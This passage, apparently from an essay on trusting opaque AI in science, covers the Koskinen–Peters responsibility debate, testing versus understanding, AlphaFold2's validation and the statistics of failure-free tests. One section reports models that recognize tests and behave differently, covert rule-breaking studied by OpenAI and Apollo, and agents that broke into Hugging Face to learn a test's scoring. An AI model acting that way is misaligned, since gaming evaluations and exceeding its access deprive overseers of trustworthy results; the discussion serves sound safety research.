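- Understanding: the person knows all the epistemically relevant elements that lead to the system's outputs.
- Control: the person can design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and its processing follows accepted procedures.

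Peters argues that Koskinen's conclusion depends on the understanding requirement, but that the necessary trust view requires only control. Developers can control an opaque system.

Peters argues that the understanding requirement is too strong by asking the reader to imagine having a three-year-old son. Parents often don't know why a child that age acts as he does, and Peters says that the boy's brain is more complex than any existing AI. Yet if the boy damages someone's property, his parents are commonly liable. So people can take responsibility for something whose workings they don't fully understand.

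The example shows that a person can owe others compensation without understanding what went wrong, but not that anyone should rely on what the child tells them. No patient would accept a three-year-old's reading of her X-ray just because his mother had promised to pay for any mistakes, since the promise is no reason to think the reading is right.

Peters's other example is harder to answer. Koskinen accepts that scientists aren't fully aware of their own thinking, such as their background assumptions. Peters takes Koskinen's sentence about opaque instruments and replaces "instrument" with "individual researcher". The sentence then implies that no one, not even the researcher, can take full responsibility for the researcher's conclusions, because no one fully understands how she reached them. That would rule out trusting any human scientist, which Peters considers absurd.

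Peters thinks scientists developed outside checks, such as methodological training, reporting guidelines and attempts to reproduce results, because they have always known that human minds are opaque. Developers can impose similar checks on AI systems, and independent auditors can examine them. Peters doesn't claim that present checks on AI are as thorough as those on scientists. He wants developers to explain why a system is reliable and suits its task, and cites Theunissen and Browning's work on institutional explanations.

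*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) also argues that people accept opaque human reasoning because of social mechanisms, which AI agents lack. A scientist can lose her reputation by publishing false results, but an AI has no reputation to lose. The paper proposes "observable workflows" as a technical substitute. These seem useful for an AI agent that searches databases, runs an analysis and writes a report, because a colleague could inspect each step. They are less useful for an X-ray classifier, because a colleague could see only the image it receives and the probability it produces.

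Peters also worries that Koskinen's view gives developers an excuse. If no one can take full responsibility for an opaque system, a company might say that it isn't responsible for the harm its classifier causes.

### Explaining a classification on request

Koskinen replied later in 2024 in *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Peters quotes the main passages of her reply in his rejoinder, *Living with Uncertainty*. There she separates moral and legal responsibility from informed epistemic responsibility, which means being able to answer for a result because one knows what it was based on. In her view, developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for building tools for which they can't take informed epistemic responsibility.

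This largely removes the worry about excuses. A company that sells a classifier without being able to answer for its outputs may be at fault for that reason. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, even argues that opaque AI leaves many people responsible. Other philosophers fear that no one will be responsible for the harm it does, because moral responsibility is usually thought to require both control and knowledge. But even if Kiener is right and six people are at fault for a missed pneumonia, perhaps none of them can say why the classifier missed it.

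Koskinen also says that informed epistemic responsibility requires someone who can "describe, upon request, the basis of the classifications used" and explain the criteria for individual cases. She argues that researchers' trust in a colleague isn't rationally grounded if they know he can't do this.

A radiologist can meet this requirement without understanding her own brain. Asked why she labelled an X-ray as pneumonia, she points to a white patch with dark airways running through it. She may have recognized the disease at a glance and noticed the airways only afterwards, but her colleague can still look at the patch and judge whether it supports the label. Koskinen had already said in her original paper that in science the justification of a claim doesn't depend on the thought process that led to it.

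Koskinen can reply to the charge that her view would rule out trusting human scientists. Scientists can usually explain a classification on request, even though they don't know everything that influenced them. Requiring such an explanation is much weaker than requiring knowledge of all the relevant elements, and it makes her position more plausible. It also makes it harder to infer from essential opacity alone that no one can take responsibility for an AI system.

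### Peters's rejoinder

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters points out that human scientists can't accurately describe every internal process behind their results. If other scientists don't need such a description to evaluate a result, he argues, it is unclear why an AI's opacity should be a problem.

Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She defends her diagnosis by pointing to amyloid plaques, the protein deposits associated with the disease, in a particular part of the brain. She adds that she trained on thousands of scans and that all her previous classifications were highly accurate. Peters thinks an opaque AI's outputs can in principle have similar support. Its developers can report its training and accuracy, and methods such as LIME and SHAP can estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to the output.

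Peters seems right about training and accuracy, since an AI may have better records of both than a doctor. The plaques are different because they are evidence about the patient. A colleague can see them on the scan and knows from medicine why they matter. A heatmap that highlights the same region may lead her to the plaques, but she still has to recognize them herself. If it highlights a region where she sees nothing unusual, it gives her no reason to accept the diagnosis. An AI's explanation is therefore as good as the neuroradiologist's only when it points to something experts already recognize as evidence.

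That is easier to check for one patient than for a large study. Suppose researchers use a classifier to label 500,000 X-rays to study whether air pollution causes pneumonia. Radiologists check a random sample of 1,000 and find 50 wrong labels, so the overall error rate is probably between 4% and 6%. But perhaps hospitals in polluted cities have older scanners, and the classifier gives higher pneumonia scores to images from those scanners. The study would then overestimate pneumonia in polluted cities, even if the overall error rate was low. If radiologists had labelled all the images, the researchers could have asked them to justify their labels, but to find this error in the classifier, they have to think of comparing the scanners.

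Peters would answer that radiologists might also be biased without knowing it, for example if they expect more disease in polluted cities. He is right that no one can "guarantee", to use Koskinen's word, that a human considered only relevant features. But researchers know from experience that expectations influence people, so they can hide the name of the city from the radiologists. They have had much less time to learn what influences a neural network.

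Peters describes several ways for developers to find out what influences their model. They can cover a highlighted feature and run the image again, compare the results of several explanation methods, or add noise to the images and check whether the explanation stays the same. They can also remove a feature that seems irrelevant, retrain the model and test it again. Peters accepts that no single method is foolproof but thinks a combination can provide strong support for an explanation. However, agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share the same faults.

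He also rejects Koskinen's description of his position, denying that he ever said verified reliability was enough. For scientists to trust the developers of an opaque model, *Living with Uncertainty* sets five conditions:

- The model is accurate.
- AI experts have verified and validated it.
- Developers design and update it together with scientists in the relevant field.
- They monitor and constrain it so that it stays reliable.
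- The explanations of its outputs are understandable, plausible and consistent, and capture its processing faithfully and completely enough.

Peters's condition about explanations brings him closer to Koskinen than his original contrast between understanding and control suggested. A developer with perfect testing and monitoring records wouldn't meet it if they had no idea what the classifier's outputs depended on. Peters admits that current methods may be far from fully satisfying his conditions.

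Finally, he argues that responsibility and trust come in degrees. People can be more or less certain about what a classification rests on, so he suggests they can also be more or less able to take responsibility for it. Research that uses opaque AI might then meet the trust condition, though possibly to a lower degree than research done entirely by humans.

This seems to describe real developers better than a choice between full responsibility and none. A developer who has tested how a classifier responds to chest drains, hospital codes and different scanners can answer for much of its behavior, but not for what it would do with an object no one has tested. A patient still needs to know how much a developer should be able to answer for. Peters leaves that to scientists and developers and says that it may depend on the stakes. A hospital would presumably want developers to answer for more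 when a classifier is used to send people home than when it is used to choose which images a radiologist reads first.

Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes a related risk in software that evaluates scientific research. She warns that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't suit. For example, a university might decide whom to promote using a score meant to flag papers with statistical errors. Developers who can answer for the score's use in flagging errors can't necessarily answer for its use in promotions.

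### What "fully understands" means

Koskinen and Peters agree that science requires trust and that an AI can't take responsibility. They disagree about premise 4, that a person who doesn't fully understand an instrument can't take informed responsibility for it. Whether the premise is true depends on what "fully" means.

If fully understanding a system means knowing *all* its epistemically relevant elements, then no one fully understands an essentially opaque AI, by Humphreys's definition of essential opacity. But responsibility can't require that much. No engineer knows the state of every weld in a bridge, and any weld might matter to whether the bridge stands. On this reading, Koskinen's comparison fails, because the engineers couldn't take responsibility for the bridge either.

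Suppose instead that taking informed responsibility means knowing enough to explain what an output is based on. This is a reasonable requirement, and the engineers meet it. But a system can be essentially opaque even if people know the elements that made the biggest difference to an output, because missing one relevant element is enough to make it opaque. Essential opacity therefore doesn't show that no one can take informed responsibility. Researchers have to find out whether anyone can for each system, and they can currently explain some outputs of large models but not most.

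So the 2023 argument doesn't work against every essentially opaque system. With the weaker requirement, though, its conclusion still holds for the many systems whose developers can't say what a particular output was based on.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) gives another reason not to demand complete explanations. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge, and finds that explanation can fail even when the people or systems involved have complete knowledge, communicate perfectly and want the same thing. Knowing more may even make insights harder to explain. This affects Koskinen's requirement that someone who understands the system can explain a classification on request, but not the claim that someone has to understand it. An engineer might fully understand an output and still be unable to explain it to a particular radiologist.

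Heidari and Mohseni (2026) defend a position close to Koskinen's in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They argue that depending on a human expert is acceptable because someone in the community understands the matter, and others can question that person, disagree with her and hold her accountable. If no human understands an AI's output, the community's understanding has a gap. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and don't expect any one scientist to understand everything.

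But Heidari and Mohseni would let a hospital use something that works before anyone can explain it, so that patients can benefit in the meantime. They want the scientific record to label such results as verified but not yet understood, and they want researchers to give priority to explaining them. So they still judge science partly by whether people understand its results.

They also say understanding is useful because it helps people anticipate, diagnose and correct failures. This applies to hospitals as much as to laboratories.

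### When the classifier fails in a way no one foresaw

Koskinen describes an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2018), who designed a small, round, brightly colored patch that anyone can print. People see a jumble of colors, but image classifiers label a photograph containing the patch as a toaster, largely regardless of what else is in it. The reason isn't entirely clear, but Brown and colleagues think that the classifiers learned to detect the most noticeable object in an image, and that the patch is more noticeable than any real object.

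A hospital could run into a similar fault by accident. Suppose cardiologists start giving one in 20 patients a new heart sensor that shows up on X-rays. For reasons no one knows, the pneumonia classifier gives a low score to every X-ray that shows the sensor. The hospital sees 100 patients with pneumonia each month, and the classifier used to miss 5 of them. Now it misses about 10, because it also misses the 5 who wear the sensor.

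The hospital has the kind of control that Peters describes. Its validation team compares the classifier's outputs with patients' later diagnoses and can switch the classifier off. If those diagnoses reveal every miss, the team will see about 10 misses in the first month, which is unusual but could be bad luck. After three months it will have seen about 29 instead of the usual 15, which is very unlikely to be chance. By then, the classifier will have missed about 14 more patients than usual. If only one patient in 100 wore the sensor, the three-month total would be about 18, and the team probably wouldn't notice anything wrong.

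Once the team suspects the sensor, it can test that suspicion without understanding the network, by digitally removing the sensor from the images and running them again. If the scores rise, the team can tell a patient what went wrong with her X-ray and stop using the classifier for anyone who wears the sensor. The team can then take informed responsibility for this part of the classifier's behavior, even though no one knows which parameters caused the fault.

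It couldn't have done so when the first patient went home. However carefully the hospital and the developer had monitored the classifier, neither could have said what her low score was based on. They were responsible for deciding to use the classifier and for having a way to catch its mistakes. If the developer had known that the network lowers its score for any bright object with sharp edges, it could have warned the hospital before anyone wore the sensor, even without knowing all the network's relevant elements.

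The developer might also have found the fault without any explanation, by pasting objects into X-rays and checking which ones changed the score. No one could have predicted this particular sensor, but Brown and colleagues had shown that an irrelevant object can mislead an image classifier, so a developer that never tested for such objects would have little excuse.

Radiologists make mistakes too, but one who had never seen the sensor would probably recognize it as a device and keep looking at the lungs. Doctors have had a long time to learn how tired, hurried or overconfident colleagues go wrong, and hospitals use second readings and other checks to catch those errors. A hospital can't design a check for a type of mistake no one there has imagined, so its best protection is someone who judges the X-ray without relying on the classifier.

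A radiologist who reads every image can find the pneumonia despite the low score, though perhaps some hours late if the classifier put the image at the bottom of her list. In a clinic without a radiologist, staff may not notice the fault until a patient comes back sicker.

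## Can testing take the place of understanding?

A developer could have found the fault with the heart sensor by testing alone. Some philosophers think that testing can justify relying on opaque systems generally, and that no one has to understand a system's mechanism as long as someone has tested the system well enough.

### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. London used such cases in 2019 to argue that testing is often a better guide than theory. Explanations can also mislead, because a treatment based on a plausible theory may fail in trials. *Starting at Go* gives the similar example of X-rays, which transformed medicine long before physicists could explain them with quantum mechanics.

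These cases show that people can reasonably rely on something whose mechanism no one knows. But a drug trial has features that many tests of AI lack. It measures what happens to patients, whereas a test of an X-ray classifier often measures only whether its outputs match the labels on stored images. A closer equivalent would randomly assign patients to radiologists who work with or without the classifier and compare how the patients fare. The classifier in use next year may also be a different network from the one tested, whereas tablets sold next year will contain the same molecule as those in the trial.

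London wants regulators to limit an AI system to the tasks it has been validated for. A regulator could do this for a pneumonia classifier, much as it approves a drug for particular diseases. This limit would be much harder to set for an assistant that people can ask to do almost anything.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a general theory of why testing can justify reliance. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. A person who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she doesn't know how her eyes work. Similarly, a scientist can be justified in believing the result of a reliable computer simulation, although no one could follow all its steps.

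The scientist still needs a way to tell that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek propose four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation:** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis:** Researchers change the model's assumptions, or compare it with other models, to see whether the result stays the same.
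- **A history of successes and failures:** Researchers look at how similar simulations have performed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** Specialists judge whether the model and its results make sense.

Three of these carry over to the X-ray classifier fairly easily. A hospital can validate the classifier on its own patients, cover the hospital code to see whether the scores change, and look up how similar classifiers did elsewhere. Radiologists can also judge its outputs, at least on images they can read themselves. Verification carries over less well. Engineers can check that the software runs the network correctly, but there is no equation for pneumonia that the network is supposed to solve, so trust in the classifier has to depend more on validation.

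*From understanding to justifying* applies computational reliabilism to AI that evaluates forensic evidence. In this version, an algorithm can be reliable despite occasional mistakes, as long as it consistently produces scientifically valid results overall. That standard is reasonable for a scientist who combines thousands of results, but less reassuring for a defendant, whose only result may be one of the mistakes.

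### Ortmann's counterexample

Koskinen objects that trust requires someone who can answer for the result, not just reliability. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps explain what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years.

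Ortmann argues that scientists may rely on AlphaFold2 even though no one understands everything it learned in training, as long as someone has established by convincing experiments that it is reliable for the purpose in question. The people who established this must also be trustworthy and have done it properly.

Ortmann's account therefore still includes trust between people, but scientists trust the people who tested the network instead of someone who understands it. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, would similarly speak of trusting only people and organizations, and of relying on AI models, so that it stays clear who is responsible.

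The people who tested AlphaFold2 can defend the claim that it is usually right about a certain kind of protein, but they can't explain what in a particular chain of amino acids led it to predict a particular shape. They therefore don't meet Koskinen's requirement that someone can describe the basis of an individual result. Ortmann's reply works only if the evidence of reliability is good enough to make that description unnecessary.

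### How scientists tested AlphaFold2

Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested methods of predicting protein shapes every two years. The organizers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers or choose an easy test. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, teams typically get three weeks to send in their predictions, and the proteins are harder to predict than most new ones. Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues warn in *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress* that whole research programs can "chase mirages" when evaluations aren't trustworthy.

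DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 87 domains, sections of protein that fold more or less independently. The error for each domain is the distance between its predicted and real backbones, measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter. AlphaFold2's median error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best method's was 2.8 Å.

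The DeepMind team then tested the network on proteins whose shapes had become public after its training data ended. For 3,144 protein chains without close relatives in that data, the median error was 1.46 Å. This was measured over whole chains, where a small mistake in how two sections fit together can produce a large error. AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, and these scores were a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

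Researchers outside DeepMind checked the scores too. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with structures that other scientists had found by experiment.

| Confidence score | Median error | Share of amino acids more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
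| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

A biologist can use this table without knowing anything about neural networks. She can rely on the parts of a prediction with high scores and test the rest, just as a radiologist can be more careful with images that show no chest drain. But even in the top group, one in ten amino acids was more than 2 Å off, and only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins have a score that high.

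Even two experimental structures of the same protein, crystallized in different ways, typically differ by 0.6 Å, compared with 1.0 Å between a prediction and an experimental structure. Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and recommend confirming important details by experiment. AlphaFold2 therefore supports Ortmann's argument, but the tests established only how reliable it is at each level of confidence, and even the highest level isn't enough for some purposes.

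### Does science know what AlphaFold2 predicts?

AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, whereas experimenters had found only about 170,000 by 2020. Most of its predictions will probably never be checked. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether they can still be scientific knowledge. She thinks computational reliabilism gives scientists a reason to trust AlphaFold in general but doesn't settle whether these predictions are knowledge, because for a new protein scientists have no measured shape or theory of folding to compare the prediction with. A good success rate isn't enough either, just as someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that her own ticket will lose.

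Zakharova sets out three claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that no one has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human has it or has any way of getting it.

She rejects the third. She argues that AlphaFold has implicitly grasped a principle of protein folding, and that science knows this principle even though no scientist does. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. He thinks something can be part of this knowledge if it makes a claim, if there are ways to filter out false claims, and if other research can build on it. AlphaFold's predictions seem to meet these conditions, since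 other scientists review, test and use them.

This goes further than the community knowledge of Hardwig's 99 physicists. Each physicist had only part of the evidence for their result, but together they had all of it. No one knows the principle that AlphaFold supposedly learned. It may not have learned one at all, and Zakharova accepts that it could be using shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature. If so, her second claim implies that its unconfirmed predictions aren't scientific knowledge after all.

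Song (2026) also emphasizes the scientific community, arguing that AlphaFold is reliable because of its ties to other scientific work and not merely because its predictions match the world. Those ties seem to help people find out whether AlphaFold is reliable rather than make it reliable, since a wrong prediction of a shape stays wrong however many laboratories use it.

Biologists can act on a prediction without settling whether it is knowledge. A laboratory can use a predicted shape to choose which of 500 molecules to test first, and if the prediction is wrong, it would mostly lose time. The laboratory would need more evidence before giving one of those molecules to a patient.

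### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but argues that their reasons can't be the same as their reasons for relying on instruments or experts. Scientists also can't rely on a good test score alone. Developers can often train several networks that do equally well on the same test but behave very differently in use. In some fields, unusual cases are so varied and so common that even a large test misses many of them.

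Galileo improved his telescopes even though the optics of his day couldn't explain how they worked. Duede thinks astronomers could still rely on a telescope because a regular physical process connects the star to the image. A computer simulation has no such direct connection to the world, but scientists know which principles they built into it and when these apply. Duede argues that a neural network offers neither kind of assurance, because it calculates its outputs with a learned function whose principles no one knows.

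The comparison with experts fails for a different reason. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it, but other mathematicians must be able to check the proof. Duede argues that even if a neural network had reasons for its outputs, no one could check those reasons in this way.

The difference from a telescope may be smaller than he suggests, since a network whose parameters stay fixed is also very regular. However, testers can conclude less from each test of a network, because they can't assume it will work on every case that lies between the ones they tried. A mercury thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly be right at 25, because mercury expands smoothly. But a neural network may classify two photographs correctly and then fail on a third, nearly identical one, as the printed toaster patch showed.

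Duede concludes that AI needs a new kind of justification, in which scientists observe the network and experiment on it, much as they would study anything else in nature. Testing would be part of this, and researchers could use interpretability to identify possible faults to test for.

### What testers have to know

A person judging a test of AlphaFold2 needs to understand proteins, but not the system's network. Most of the shapes in its training data come from crystals, and a protein in a living cell may behave differently. To address this, Bartolec and colleagues used chemicals to link parts of proteins that were close together in human cells, then checked whether the predicted shapes also put those parts close together. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reports that, for proteins with no experimental structure, 92% of the links within a protein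 fitted AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions, about as good a result as for experimental structures. But someone had to know how crystals differ from cells to see why the experiment was necessary.

Testers also have to know whether the score measures what the user cares about. An error of 1.1 Å hardly matters to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins whose shapes differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it could matter a lot to a chemist fitting a drug into a small pocket in the protein. AlphaFold2's excellent score at CASP was for the backbone, which isn't enough to determine whether her drug will fit. She also needs to know the positions of the side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Terwilliger and colleagues found that at least 7% of the side chains in fairly confident parts of the predictions contradicted the experimental data. AlphaFold2 also doesn't take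 into account molecules that attach to the protein, as a drug would.

Test results can also go out of date. AlphaFold2 doesn't change after its release, and a given protein will fold in the same way next year, so the results from 2020 are still good evidence of how it performs. They don't apply to AlphaFold 3, which is a different model. A hospital's classifier needs new tests more often, and the validation team has to know which changes require them. A new font on the screen shouldn't affect the scores, but a new way of cropping the images might.

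### 3,000 tests without a failure

Even a perfect test result leaves room for failures. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 3,000 independent questions about medicines, chosen at random from the kind that users ask, and finds no dangerous answers. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. The company can find the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

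(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

If the failure rate were higher than 0.1%, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. But if people use the chatbot a million times a day, a 0.1% rate would still mean about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

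| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures per day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

By contrast, if a hospital uses a classifier on 50 patients a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would amount to about one failure every 20 days. A radiologist who also reads the images might well catch it.

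The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the company wrote only 30 questions and asked each in 100 different ways, it may have learned little more than it would from 30 tests. In the worst case, where the wording makes no difference, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. Someone who sees only the number 3,000 can't tell whether the tests were independent, so she needs to ask how the company came up with the questions.

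Failures can also add up when an AI agent does a task in many steps. *Evidence-based AI* warns that small early errors can compound into confident but wrong recommendations. If each of 50 steps has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, and any mistake spoils the result, about 5% of tasks will fail. A company that tested each step separately would have to calculate this combined failure rate before telling users how reliable the agent is.

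### When a model recognizes a test

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, but a language model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training reduced one model's rate of covert actions, that of o3, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.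 The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published five months later, noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real-world use.

Many tests contain obviously invented companies or suspiciously convenient opportunities to misbehave, so a model may recognize a test from these clues without trying to deceive anyone. Recognizing a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently to learn about the test's scoring.

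Test results are less informative if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent breaks rules only when it thinks no one is testing it, and it recognizes nine out of ten tests. If a company runs 3,000 tests and sees no violations, only about 300 of them could have revealed one. The company can then rule out only a failure rate above 1%, so at a million uses a day there could be as many as 10,000 violations. If all 3,000 tests could have revealed a violation, the limit would be 0.1%, or 1,000 violations a day. If the agent recognized every test, the results wouldn't show how often it breaks rules in use, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

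Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real requests, and they can look inside the model for signs that it has classified a task as a test. They can also monitor the agent in use. If it breaks rules more often in use than in testing, the test results underestimated the risk, although by then the agent may already have done some harm.

### A protein predictor and a general-purpose agent

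The table compares AlphaFold2 with a general-purpose agent that can browse websites, write programs and send emails for its user.

| | AlphaFold2 | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tests resemble real use? | Mostly, and scientists can check the exceptions by experiment | Hard to tell, because users keep finding new tasks for it |
| Does the score capture what matters? | Yes for the shape of the backbone, less so for designing drugs | Only partly, because an agent can finish a task and cause harm along the way |
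| When do the results expire? | When DeepMind changes the model or biologists use it for something new | Whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools |
| What does a rare failure do? | It gives a wrong shape, which a later experiment may reveal | It may delete files or send private data before anyone notices |
| Could it recognize a test? | It receives the same kind of input in tests and in use, so there is little to recognize | Yes, from clues in the task or its surroundings |

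*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* suggests that people may need different notions of trust for AI tools and AI that acts with some independence. Ortmann requires evidence that a system is reliable in a given context. This points to one practical difference, because a general-purpose agent has no single context in which anyone could establish its reliability.

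A company can rely more on testing if it restricts what an AI system may do. A clinic could use an agent only to book appointments, test it on thousands of past requests and block its access to medical records. The worst failures would then be missed or duplicate appointments, which the staff can notice and correct. If the clinic later lets the same agent renew prescriptions, patients can infer very little from its booking record about whether they will get the right dose.
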